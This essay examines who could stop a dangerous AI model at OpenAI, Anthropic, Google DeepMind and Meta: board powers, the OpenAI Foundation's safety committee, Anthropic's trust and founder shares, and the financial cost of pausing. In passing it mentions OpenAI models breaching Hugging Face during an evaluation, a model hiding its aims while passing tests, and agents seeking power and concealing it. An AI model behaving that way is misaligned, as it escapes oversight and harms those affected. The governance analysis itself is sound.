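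The testimony revealed more about how the directors had prepared. Sutskever had relied heavily on what Murati told him. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of a previous job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, but he did not check it with that executive. He also repeated, without asking Brockman, a claim that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from an earlier employer. He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the internal safety review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo named several people the directors might speak to, but Sutskever could not recall any discussion of doing so. When asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

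He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected staff to feel strongly for or against the dismissal. This was a serious misjudgement by someone who had worked with them for years. It suggests the directors had no plan for a revolt because they did not think one was likely.

The former directors also disagree about how much support there was for merging with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more open to it than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that this was false, that she had not arranged the call, and that the others had not supported a merger. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing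 her from the board. A few weeks later, they both voted to dismiss Altman.

Nearly every witness had something to gain or lose. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Altman his reputation and Nadella his investment. Sutskever still held OpenAI shares, which he valued at about $7 billion, according to CTech, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence against Altman is more persuasive because he was criticising the head of a company in which he had so much money. His criticism of the board's methods is credible because those methods were largely his own. Murati's evidence is harder to assess. Field concluded in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the records she produced mostly confuse her own story.

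### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Some people see the episode as proof that a non-profit board cannot prevail against a company's staff and investors, whatever its bylaws say. Others think these directors lost because they prepared badly and explained nothing. The difference matters a great deal when designing a board to stop a dangerous model. Better directors with the same powers might succeed if the second view is right, but if no board could have won, those powers are much weaker than they appear.

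Plenty of evidence indicates that the board handled the dismissal clumsily. It had no permanent successor ready, and the interim chief executive it appointed promptly worked to reverse its decision. It told Microsoft nothing, although Microsoft's response would determine whether staff had anywhere to go. Nadella testified that he asked about serious misconduct and never got a clear answer. With a clear answer, Microsoft might have stayed neutral, or at least waited before offering jobs to the entire company. Staff also had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. The board would surely have faced fewer than 747 signatures if it had published its evidence on the first day.

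However, the two people who knew the evidence best both came to support Altman's return. Murati had supplied much of it, and within two days she was trying to bring him back. Sutskever had written the memo, but he signed the letter because he believed that the company would otherwise be destroyed. He had not changed his mind about Altman, and in 2026 he still told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. For Sutskever, at least, further explanation would have made no difference, since he was already convinced that the dismissal was justified and still preferred to reverse it once enough of his colleagues were ready to leave.

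The directors also had a reason for the secrecy that ruined their preparation, since preparing carefully might have stopped them from acting at all. To win over Microsoft, line up a successor and sound out senior staff, they would have had to tell many people, one of whom would probably have told Altman. He was a director himself, with powerful allies among investors, and the other directors feared that he would use any warning to stop them. The speed with which he organised his return suggests they were right.

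Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different stages of the crisis. Better preparation might have kept the staff from uniting, or kept Microsoft from offering them jobs. The board's only realistic chance of winning was in the first day or two, before that offer and the staff letter, but during that time it had neither a clear explanation for the dismissal nor a settled successor. This is a judgement about a single case, with an unusually popular chief executive and a partner that could absorb the whole company. With the same bylaws, a board might be much stronger at a developer whose staff had nowhere comparable to go.

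The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, which probably helped them less than its founders had hoped. They could and did ignore their own financial interests, but they needed the cooperation of people who owned shares or had invested billions of dollars. Even a board under no financial pressure can be unable to protect its decisions from people with money at stake.

### Would staff resist a pause?

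An order to pause a model would be less likely to provoke a staff revolt than the dismissal was. A short pause does not remove an admired leader, it leaves employees' jobs and shares intact, and the board can describe it as temporary. The board may also have better evidence, since engineers can examine a fault in a model for themselves, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 could not judge what Altman had told the directors in private. Many people at AI developers took their jobs partly because they worry about dangerous AI, and some of them would presumably welcome the order.

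OpenAI's staff carried out the two-week training pause of August 2026, but the company's managers had ordered it after a public security breach. Nobody has yet seen how staff would respond if a board ordered a pause against the chief executive's wishes.

If a chief executive refuses to pause a model, the board's main sanction is dismissal, which could lead staff to threaten to leave, as they did in November 2023. A chief executive who is confident of the staff's support, and of a partner with spare computers, can refuse or delay an order, knowing that the directors may not dare to dismiss them. The threat of staff leaving can therefore weaken a board's power to stop a model even if no employee objects to the pause itself.

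The length of the pause also matters. Few people would leave a company over two lost weeks. If a board halted its best model for a year, staff would see their shares lose value while competitors overtook the company and offered them jobs. The evidence for a pause might also be much less obvious. A handful of specialists might believe a model was hiding its aims even though every standard test looked good. The board would then be asking hundreds of people to accept a heavy loss based on the judgment of a few, much as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

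A threat by staff to resign is in one respect weaker against a pause than against a dismissal. OpenAI's directors wanted the company to carry on under someone else, so mass resignations would have defeated their purpose. A board that wants to stop a training run might be willing to accept mass resignations, because the run could not continue for long without the people who manage it.

But this helps only with pausing, and only at that company. Rolling back or retraining the model would still require the people who had left. Models already released would stay in use with fewer people monitoring them, unless somebody switched them off before leaving. The staff might also resume the same work elsewhere. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft in 2023, they would have had ample computing power and some rights to the technology, at a company where OpenAI's non-profit board had no authority.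 If they had left because of a pause, the dangerous project could have restarted there within months under people who had just rejected the reasons for stopping it.

The events of 2023 may also affect future boards before any dispute begins. OpenAI restructured again in 2025, and its non-profit still appoints the directors. Yet Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal, and described a new board that puts the company under more pressure to deliver returns to investors. Directors who remember what happened to their predecessors may avoid giving an order they expect to be overturned. They may also prepare better, by agreeing in advance with the chief executive, senior staff and the main supplier of computing power on what evidence would justify a pause. Staff who had accepted those conditions would find it harder to treat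 the order as an attack on the company.

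## Who has the legal power to stop a model

Dismissing the chief executive is a drastic way to stop a model. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in 2023, but he was soon reinstated. OpenAI now has a committee that can block a release without dismissing anyone. At Anthropic, the main check on managers is still the power to choose directors.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit that controlled the business would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so both could have objected. Delaware's attorney general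 represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from both offices. Its restructuring, completed in October 2025, still created a public benefit corporation but left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of it.

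The Foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. A stake of that size would not normally give it control, but the Foundation also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. If it gave up those shares, it could lose control of the company and still be very rich.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, makes it difficult but not impossible to end the Foundation's control of the company's board. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, or to an amendment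 that ends its sole right to appoint directors. During that time the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but has no veto and would have to go to court to block the change. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so someone else may be able to remove them too.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore has a good defense if shareholders complain. But the memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a review of the company's compliance. A cut in the computing budget for monitoring, for example, could count as a safety decision or an ordinary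 business one.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Most decisions about a model never reach a board. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. When the board set up the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, the chief executive, was a member, according to OpenAI (2024). The board gave the committee broader authority that September, and Altman left. The committee now belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, is barred from serving on the commercial company's board.

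Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power matters because thresholds cover only dangers that someone foresaw. The committee could use it to hold back a model like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which had done well on OpenAI's standard tests. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

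A governance crisis might leave the committee distracted or unable to meet. A release that needs its approval would then have to wait, but a release that it can stop only by ordering a halt would go ahead. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval. Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that the committee does a final review before releases. A model already in training or in use probably stays that way until somebody orders otherwise.

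The committee's authority over training is less clear than its authority over releases. It oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release, with no mention of stopping a training run or ending the staff's own use of a model. The committee could argue that its approval right covers these steps, but a company determined to continue could dispute this. This gap matters because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a halt to releases would not have prevented.

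Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best available evidence that the committee has real influence. However, Kolter gave few details, and a chief executive who accepts a short delay may still resist a longer one.

Kolter is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety, so he should not have to learn of a release from Twitter, which is how Toner said the board learned of one in 2022. But he still depends on the company's executives for information, and if they mislead the directors, they will mislead him too.

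The committee's members are all part-time. The company must provide the Foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff overseeing the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation after the breach.

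### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreement. The same people therefore run the business and supervise it for the charity. If the other two directors wanted the Foundation to replace the company's board for ignoring a safety order, they would need four of the nine to vote with them to reach a majority of six. Those four would be voting to remove themselves or their colleagues.

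The overlap grew in July 2026, when two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027. Both banks are significant customers of OpenAI.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition about six weeks before the deadline, on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in model evaluations or in anything that concerns OpenAI. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends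 the company's board meetings without a vote.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He argued that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that each improvement would then speed up the next. Developers also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were only his own beliefs. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

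Someone with these views is more likely than most directors to vote for an expensive halt, and Christiano has the expertise to question a technical briefing. But he is only one member of the committee and one of the Foundation's 11 directors.

*OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the company had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It said the timing of Christiano's appointment looked like public relations, since it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. It also objected to OpenAI's business deals with companies in which its leaders have a personal stake, including a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares.

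Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, is more favourable. She told Stokel-Walker that the terms offer stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants. But she shares the concern about directors who sit on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She is right that the terms improve on the 2024 plan, which gave the non-profit no role in safety. The critics hold OpenAI to the higher standard of a charity whose directors have no competing duties, and it falls well short of that.

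Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries that the Foundation's directors have too much freedom. He told Gioino (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026) that they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023, who he thinks harmed the cause they meant to serve. He and Idan Reiter compare them with the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, who in 2021 refused to renew its Israeli distributor's licence. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the distributor permanent rights.

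Fried's worry is compatible with the critics' complaint, because the Foundation's directors have the legal power to act drastically but the present ones have many reasons not to. Fried also doesn't expect the present directors to do much that is drastic, but he argues that a structure has to work for decades, under people not yet known. If the 2025 terms got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change them.

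### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the aim is to let trustees balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the number of directors the Trust could elect would rise gradually. The Trust can now elect and remove four of the seven directors.

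In October 2026 one of the five trustee seats was empty. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the other trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

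The trustees cannot order anyone to stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's listing documents explicitly deny them authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and offering advice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers fit that description, since they have run and advised large institutions but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They would probably need help to judge a disputed claim that a model was hiding its aims.

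Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the sale, Anthropic created another special share, Class F, for a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares.

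Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Among the founders, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

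The Trust's power also depends on who can change the rules. Until the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust and remove its directors. Fried liked this because trustees who knew investors could remove them would not go too far. Others saw it as a serious flaw, since the Trust exists to act against people with a great deal of money at stake. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the agreement behind the Trust could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody intended this.

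Since the listing, public shareholders cannot win a general vote against the founders. Changing the structure requires agreement from several groups, of which the founders now matter most. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to reverse their board's decision. At Anthropic, staff who sided with the founders could do much the same by voting. That may be less destructive than a mass resignation, since the company would keep its staff, but it also makes the Trust's majority on the board less secure than it looks. If the founders left, the Trust would be in charge.

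Anthropic's listing documents do not make clear who would make the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Without one, the chief executive would normally decide under the company's safety framework, unless the board stepped in. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

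Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose, whereas OpenAI's directors must disregard financial interests when the issue is safety. An Anthropic director could still justify an expensive halt, because the law allows directors to give safety more weight than profit. But a colleague who opposed the halt could legitimately cite the losses.

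### Developers with a parent company or a controlling founder

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but it has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Alphabet's executives can overrule the head of Google DeepMind on any model, and they answer to Alphabet's board.

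*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet with OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that their differences in structure hardly matter, because all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. The delays Kolter described are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but they may have cost OpenAI very little. None of the three has yet had to choose between its mission and something like a year's revenue.

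At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The directors could in theory dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them. Nobody else in the company can therefore overrule his decision on whether to stop a model. Anthropic's founders hold a similar majority of general votes, but they have to agree among themselves and they choose only three of seven directors.

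### If the chief executive refuses to stop a model

Suppose that a developer's safety staff conclude that a model is dangerous and the chief executive will not stop it. The people who could overrule the chief executive differ greatly between companies:

| Developer | Who could order a stop | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, or the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but may not be able to halt training | What executives tell the company's board, plus whatever the committee asks for |
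| Anthropic | The board, where the Trust chooses four of the seven directors | What executives tell the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's executives or board | Internal reports from within the same company |
| Meta | The board in law, but Zuckerberg could replace its members | What Zuckerberg and his executives tell the board |

Alphabet could probably stop a model fastest, since a senior executive can order it within hours and staff are used to obeying such orders. But if Alphabet's leaders did not want to stop, no separate body would have a duty to put safety first.

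OpenAI's committee could presumably meet by telephone the same day. If the chief executive ignored its order, the Foundation could sue under the contract, ask an attorney general to intervene or replace the company's directors. Most of these steps would take weeks or months, while a release takes minutes. In the meantime, engineers would have to choose whom to obey. A written order from a committee with clear legal authority might help them refuse to launch the model without appearing to rebel.

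Anthropic's board could overrule Dario Amodei or dismiss him. If the three directors elected by the founders supported him, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote against him, and one change of mind would be enough to save him. OpenAI's board had the same number of votes against Altman in 2023, and one of the four, Sutskever, changed sides within days. The trustees could replace any of the Trust's directors who refused to act, but they would first have to understand the problem, agree among themselves and find new directors willing to join during a crisis, which could easily take weeks. With one trustee seat empty, they could also split two against two.

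### If the chief executive is replaced overnight

A new chief executive of OpenAI would immediately gain the power to approve releases, but the Safety and Security Committee would keep its members and authority because it belongs to the Foundation. This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors who supervised safety lost their seats in the dispute over who would run the company.

The protection is weaker if the new chief executive has the support of most of the Foundation's directors, who could presumably change the committee's membership. The California memorandum requires notice of any material change to the committee's authority but not to its membership, though the chair must stay off the company's board. Delaware's terms require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover removing the committee's members. The new chief executive would also control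 the staff who brief the committee, so Kolter and Christiano might not know what to ask.

At Anthropic, a new chief executive would answer to the same seven directors. But if the board had removed Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, those founders would still hold 50.1% of the general votes and could try to win over the employees. Staff might be unsure for weeks whether the new leader would last, as OpenAI's employees were for four days. If most of the founders left and only one or two remained in the founders' company, those who remained could apparently cast the 50.1% alone until the share lapsed 90 days later.

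OpenAI's on-call staff can act faster than any of these bodies, and they can pause an activity without asking the chief executive. They have this power under an internal rule, which a new chief executive could try to change on the first day. The change might need the committee's approval, depending on the terms of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

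## How new owners and investors change the cost of stopping

The people with the legal power to stop a model must also decide whether the company can afford to stop it, which depends on who finances the company and on what terms. A new owner, a large investor or a stock market listing can therefore make a pause less likely without taking away anyone's authority to order one.

### How money affects the decision

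A developer that withdraws a model loses what customers would have paid to use it. Anthropic could lose that revenue very quickly, because many of its business customers pay by usage and can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Such customers provided about 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Some of those who switched to a competitor would probably stay there. Rolling back a model costs less, since customers can keep using the older version. Pausing a training run loses no sales at first, but it delays the next product, and rivals may release theirs in the meantime.

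Much of a developer's spending continues during a pause. Developers reserve computers years ahead, often under contracts that require them to pay whether or not they use the machines. A training pause can leave many of these machines idle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times what it spent on running models for customers. During a pause, it could use some of this capacity to serve customers or investigate the fault. Withdrawing its main product would be worse, because it might not have enough other work for the machines.

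A company whose bills are growing also depends on investors' confidence. Investors pay for shares according to what they expect the company to earn, and a long pause lowers those expectations. The company then has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. If it was counting on that money to pay for computers it had already ordered, a delay to one model could threaten the whole business. Lévesque traces AI developers' preference for profit to this constant need to raise money.

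Some investors are also suppliers. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computers, invest in it, distribute its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warns that their interests may differ from its own. A supplier that disliked a long pause might offer worse terms for the next contract, though it could not order Anthropic to end the pause.

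Employees often receive much of their pay in shares, so a pause that lowers the share price costs money to the people who would have to recommend, approve and carry it out. After a stock market listing, staff can see the price every day and can sell their shares once any restrictions expire. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens their personal motive to keep the price high, although they may still want to have more to give away.

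Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to its shareholders. They can usually decide what is good for the business in the long run, so they could defend a pause as a way to avoid lawsuits or lost customers. They have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in 2022 was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh such doubts. An AI developer's directors could face the same choice if a bidder offered a very high price but seemed likely to abandon the company's safety rules.

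### A month's pause at two companies

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of fixed payments. Suppose that two companies each earn $1 billion a month from a single model. Each spends $700 million on computing and $200 million on everything else, mostly salaries, which leaves a profit of $100 million. The lightly committed company must pay $100 million of its computing bill whatever happens, and the other $600 million depends on how much computing it uses. For the heavily committed company, $600 million is fixed and only $100 million depends on use.

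If each company withdraws its model for a month and sells nothing, the lightly committed one still has to pay $300 million (100 + 200) and the heavily committed one $800 million (600 + 200). Both lose less money in a rollback, because the table assumes that customers buy 80% as much of the older version.

| Result for the month | Lightly committed | Heavily committed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal month | $100 million profit | $100 million profit |
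| Model rolled back, 80% of normal sales | $20 million profit | $80 million loss |
| Model withdrawn, no sales | $300 million loss | $800 million loss |

Withdrawing the model leaves the lightly committed company $400 million worse off than in a normal month, and the heavily committed company $900 million worse off. With $2.4 billion in the bank, the lightly committed company could keep its model off the market for eight months, and the heavily committed one for three.

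The gap persists after the pause if some customers never come back. Suppose each company permanently loses a tenth of its sales, or $100 million a month. The lightly committed company saves $60 million a month on computing, so it is $40 million a month worse off. The heavily committed company saves only $10 million, so it is $90 million a month worse off, which is almost all of its profit.

These figures leave out the advantages of reserving computers early. Reserved computers usually cost less per hour, and a company that has them can start retraining a model at once, while one that rents as needed may find none available. Large commitments can therefore make a developer better able to retrain a model but less willing to withdraw it.

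### The scale of the commitments

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* estimates that the computing deals Anthropic made in the eleven months to August 2026 total up to $517 billion. Reuters found a similar figure, at least $518 billion over a decade, in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. About 80% of that sum was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computing power. If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it agreed to, it must pay the difference.

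Other contracts are more flexible. Anthropic's agreements with Musk's AI company, xAI, could cost it up to $84.5 billion through 2029, but they are largely cancellable with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would save nothing on them during a pause of a few weeks, but could save a lot if it stopped for a year.

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, mostly for computing and extending to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The published totals do not all count the same contracts, so the difference between them is a poor guide to how fast the commitments are growing. The whole amount is also not certain, since $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*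 (2026). Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

The payments due soon matter most for a pause. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about $5.7 billion a month, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If its revenue stopped growing, it could not quite cover these obligations, let alone salaries. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

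Anthropic could afford to pause for a month. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had $131 billion on hand, before its share sale brought in more. Losing all revenue for a month, at the third quarter's rate, would cost it about 4% of that. The pressure against a short pause would come mainly from lost growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital behind AI developers "bets on speed" and will not let them slow down, which is too strong a claim, at least for a short pause.

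That pressure will probably increase. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, which implies an average of well over $100 billion a year after the first twelve months. A pause in 2029 could therefore be much harder to afford than one in 2026, unless revenue grows to match.

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company reserves too little computing capacity, it will lose customers to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may be unable to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. Because a pause reduces revenue much as weak demand does, this caution also leaves some money for a pause. That money may not cover a pause and weak demand at the same time, and a serious incident could easily cause both.

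Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards ask the finance chief to estimate the effects of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The estimate would include the computing bills that would continue, what the company owes its customers, and the effects on cash, pay and the forecasts given to investors. Anthropic would probably have enough cash, since even 90 days without any sales would lose it roughly $17 billion in revenue. A delay would be more likely to hurt its forecasts and the value of its employees' shares.

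### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warns investors that safety may cost them money. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Sharma, the company also says that it may delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use after assessing the risks. Shareholders who lose money because of such a delay would find it hard to argue that they had not been warned.

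The directors' duty to balance this purpose against profit is still weaker than a promise to put safety first. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The trustees meant to protect the mission also have less control than their majority on the board suggests. They can fill or vacate one of their four seats only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

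Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Its main business plan is to use AI to speed up its AI research, and it believes it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A long training pause would interrupt that work.

Anthropic has already made one costly decision on principle. It refused to grant the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department designated the company a national security risk, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation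 in court and was still fighting it in October, when it was also warning investors that it could lose other customers because of the dispute.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will give up some revenue for a principle. However, the company was privately owned at the time, and withdrawing its best model would cost far more than the refusal, which still let it sell the same models to almost everyone else.

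### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has put off the pressures of a stock market listing for now. It filed confidentially for one in June 2026, but on 11 September Altman told Fortune that it would not happen that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He wanted time to work out what safety and alignment would require, and how the industry and governments could cooperate. He said OpenAI felt no pressure to list.

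Taken at face value, this is evidence that developers don't always put raising money first. Delaying the listing also keeps later pauses somewhat easier, because a private company has no public share price to protect and no quarterly forecasts to meet.

Safety cannot fully explain the timing, though. On 8 July, two months before Altman's interview, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentioned a report that OpenAI had pushed its listing back to 2027. OpenAI may have expected a disappointing price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, largely because Anthropic had focused early on business customers.

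Bad publicity was another possible reason. In the week before the interview, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI would also have had to describe its recent security failures in a prospectus, and investors can sue if a prospectus contains misleading statements. Altman's "ill-advised moment" could refer to any of these worries or to a sincere concern about safety.

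OpenAI delayed a sale of shares but did not delay a model. The day before the interview, it launched a version of ChatGPT for financial firms that ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had worried the company in August.

### DeepMind, Inflection and xAI

A sale or merger can change who controls a developer much faster than a listing does. DeepMind, Inflection and xAI each came under new owners or lost most of their staff to a larger company. None of these cases involved a known attempt to stop a dangerous model, so they mainly show what happened to the people and promises that correcting a model would depend on.

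Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. It never disclosed who sat on the board, and outsiders do not know whether it influenced any decision. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused. According to the Journal, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

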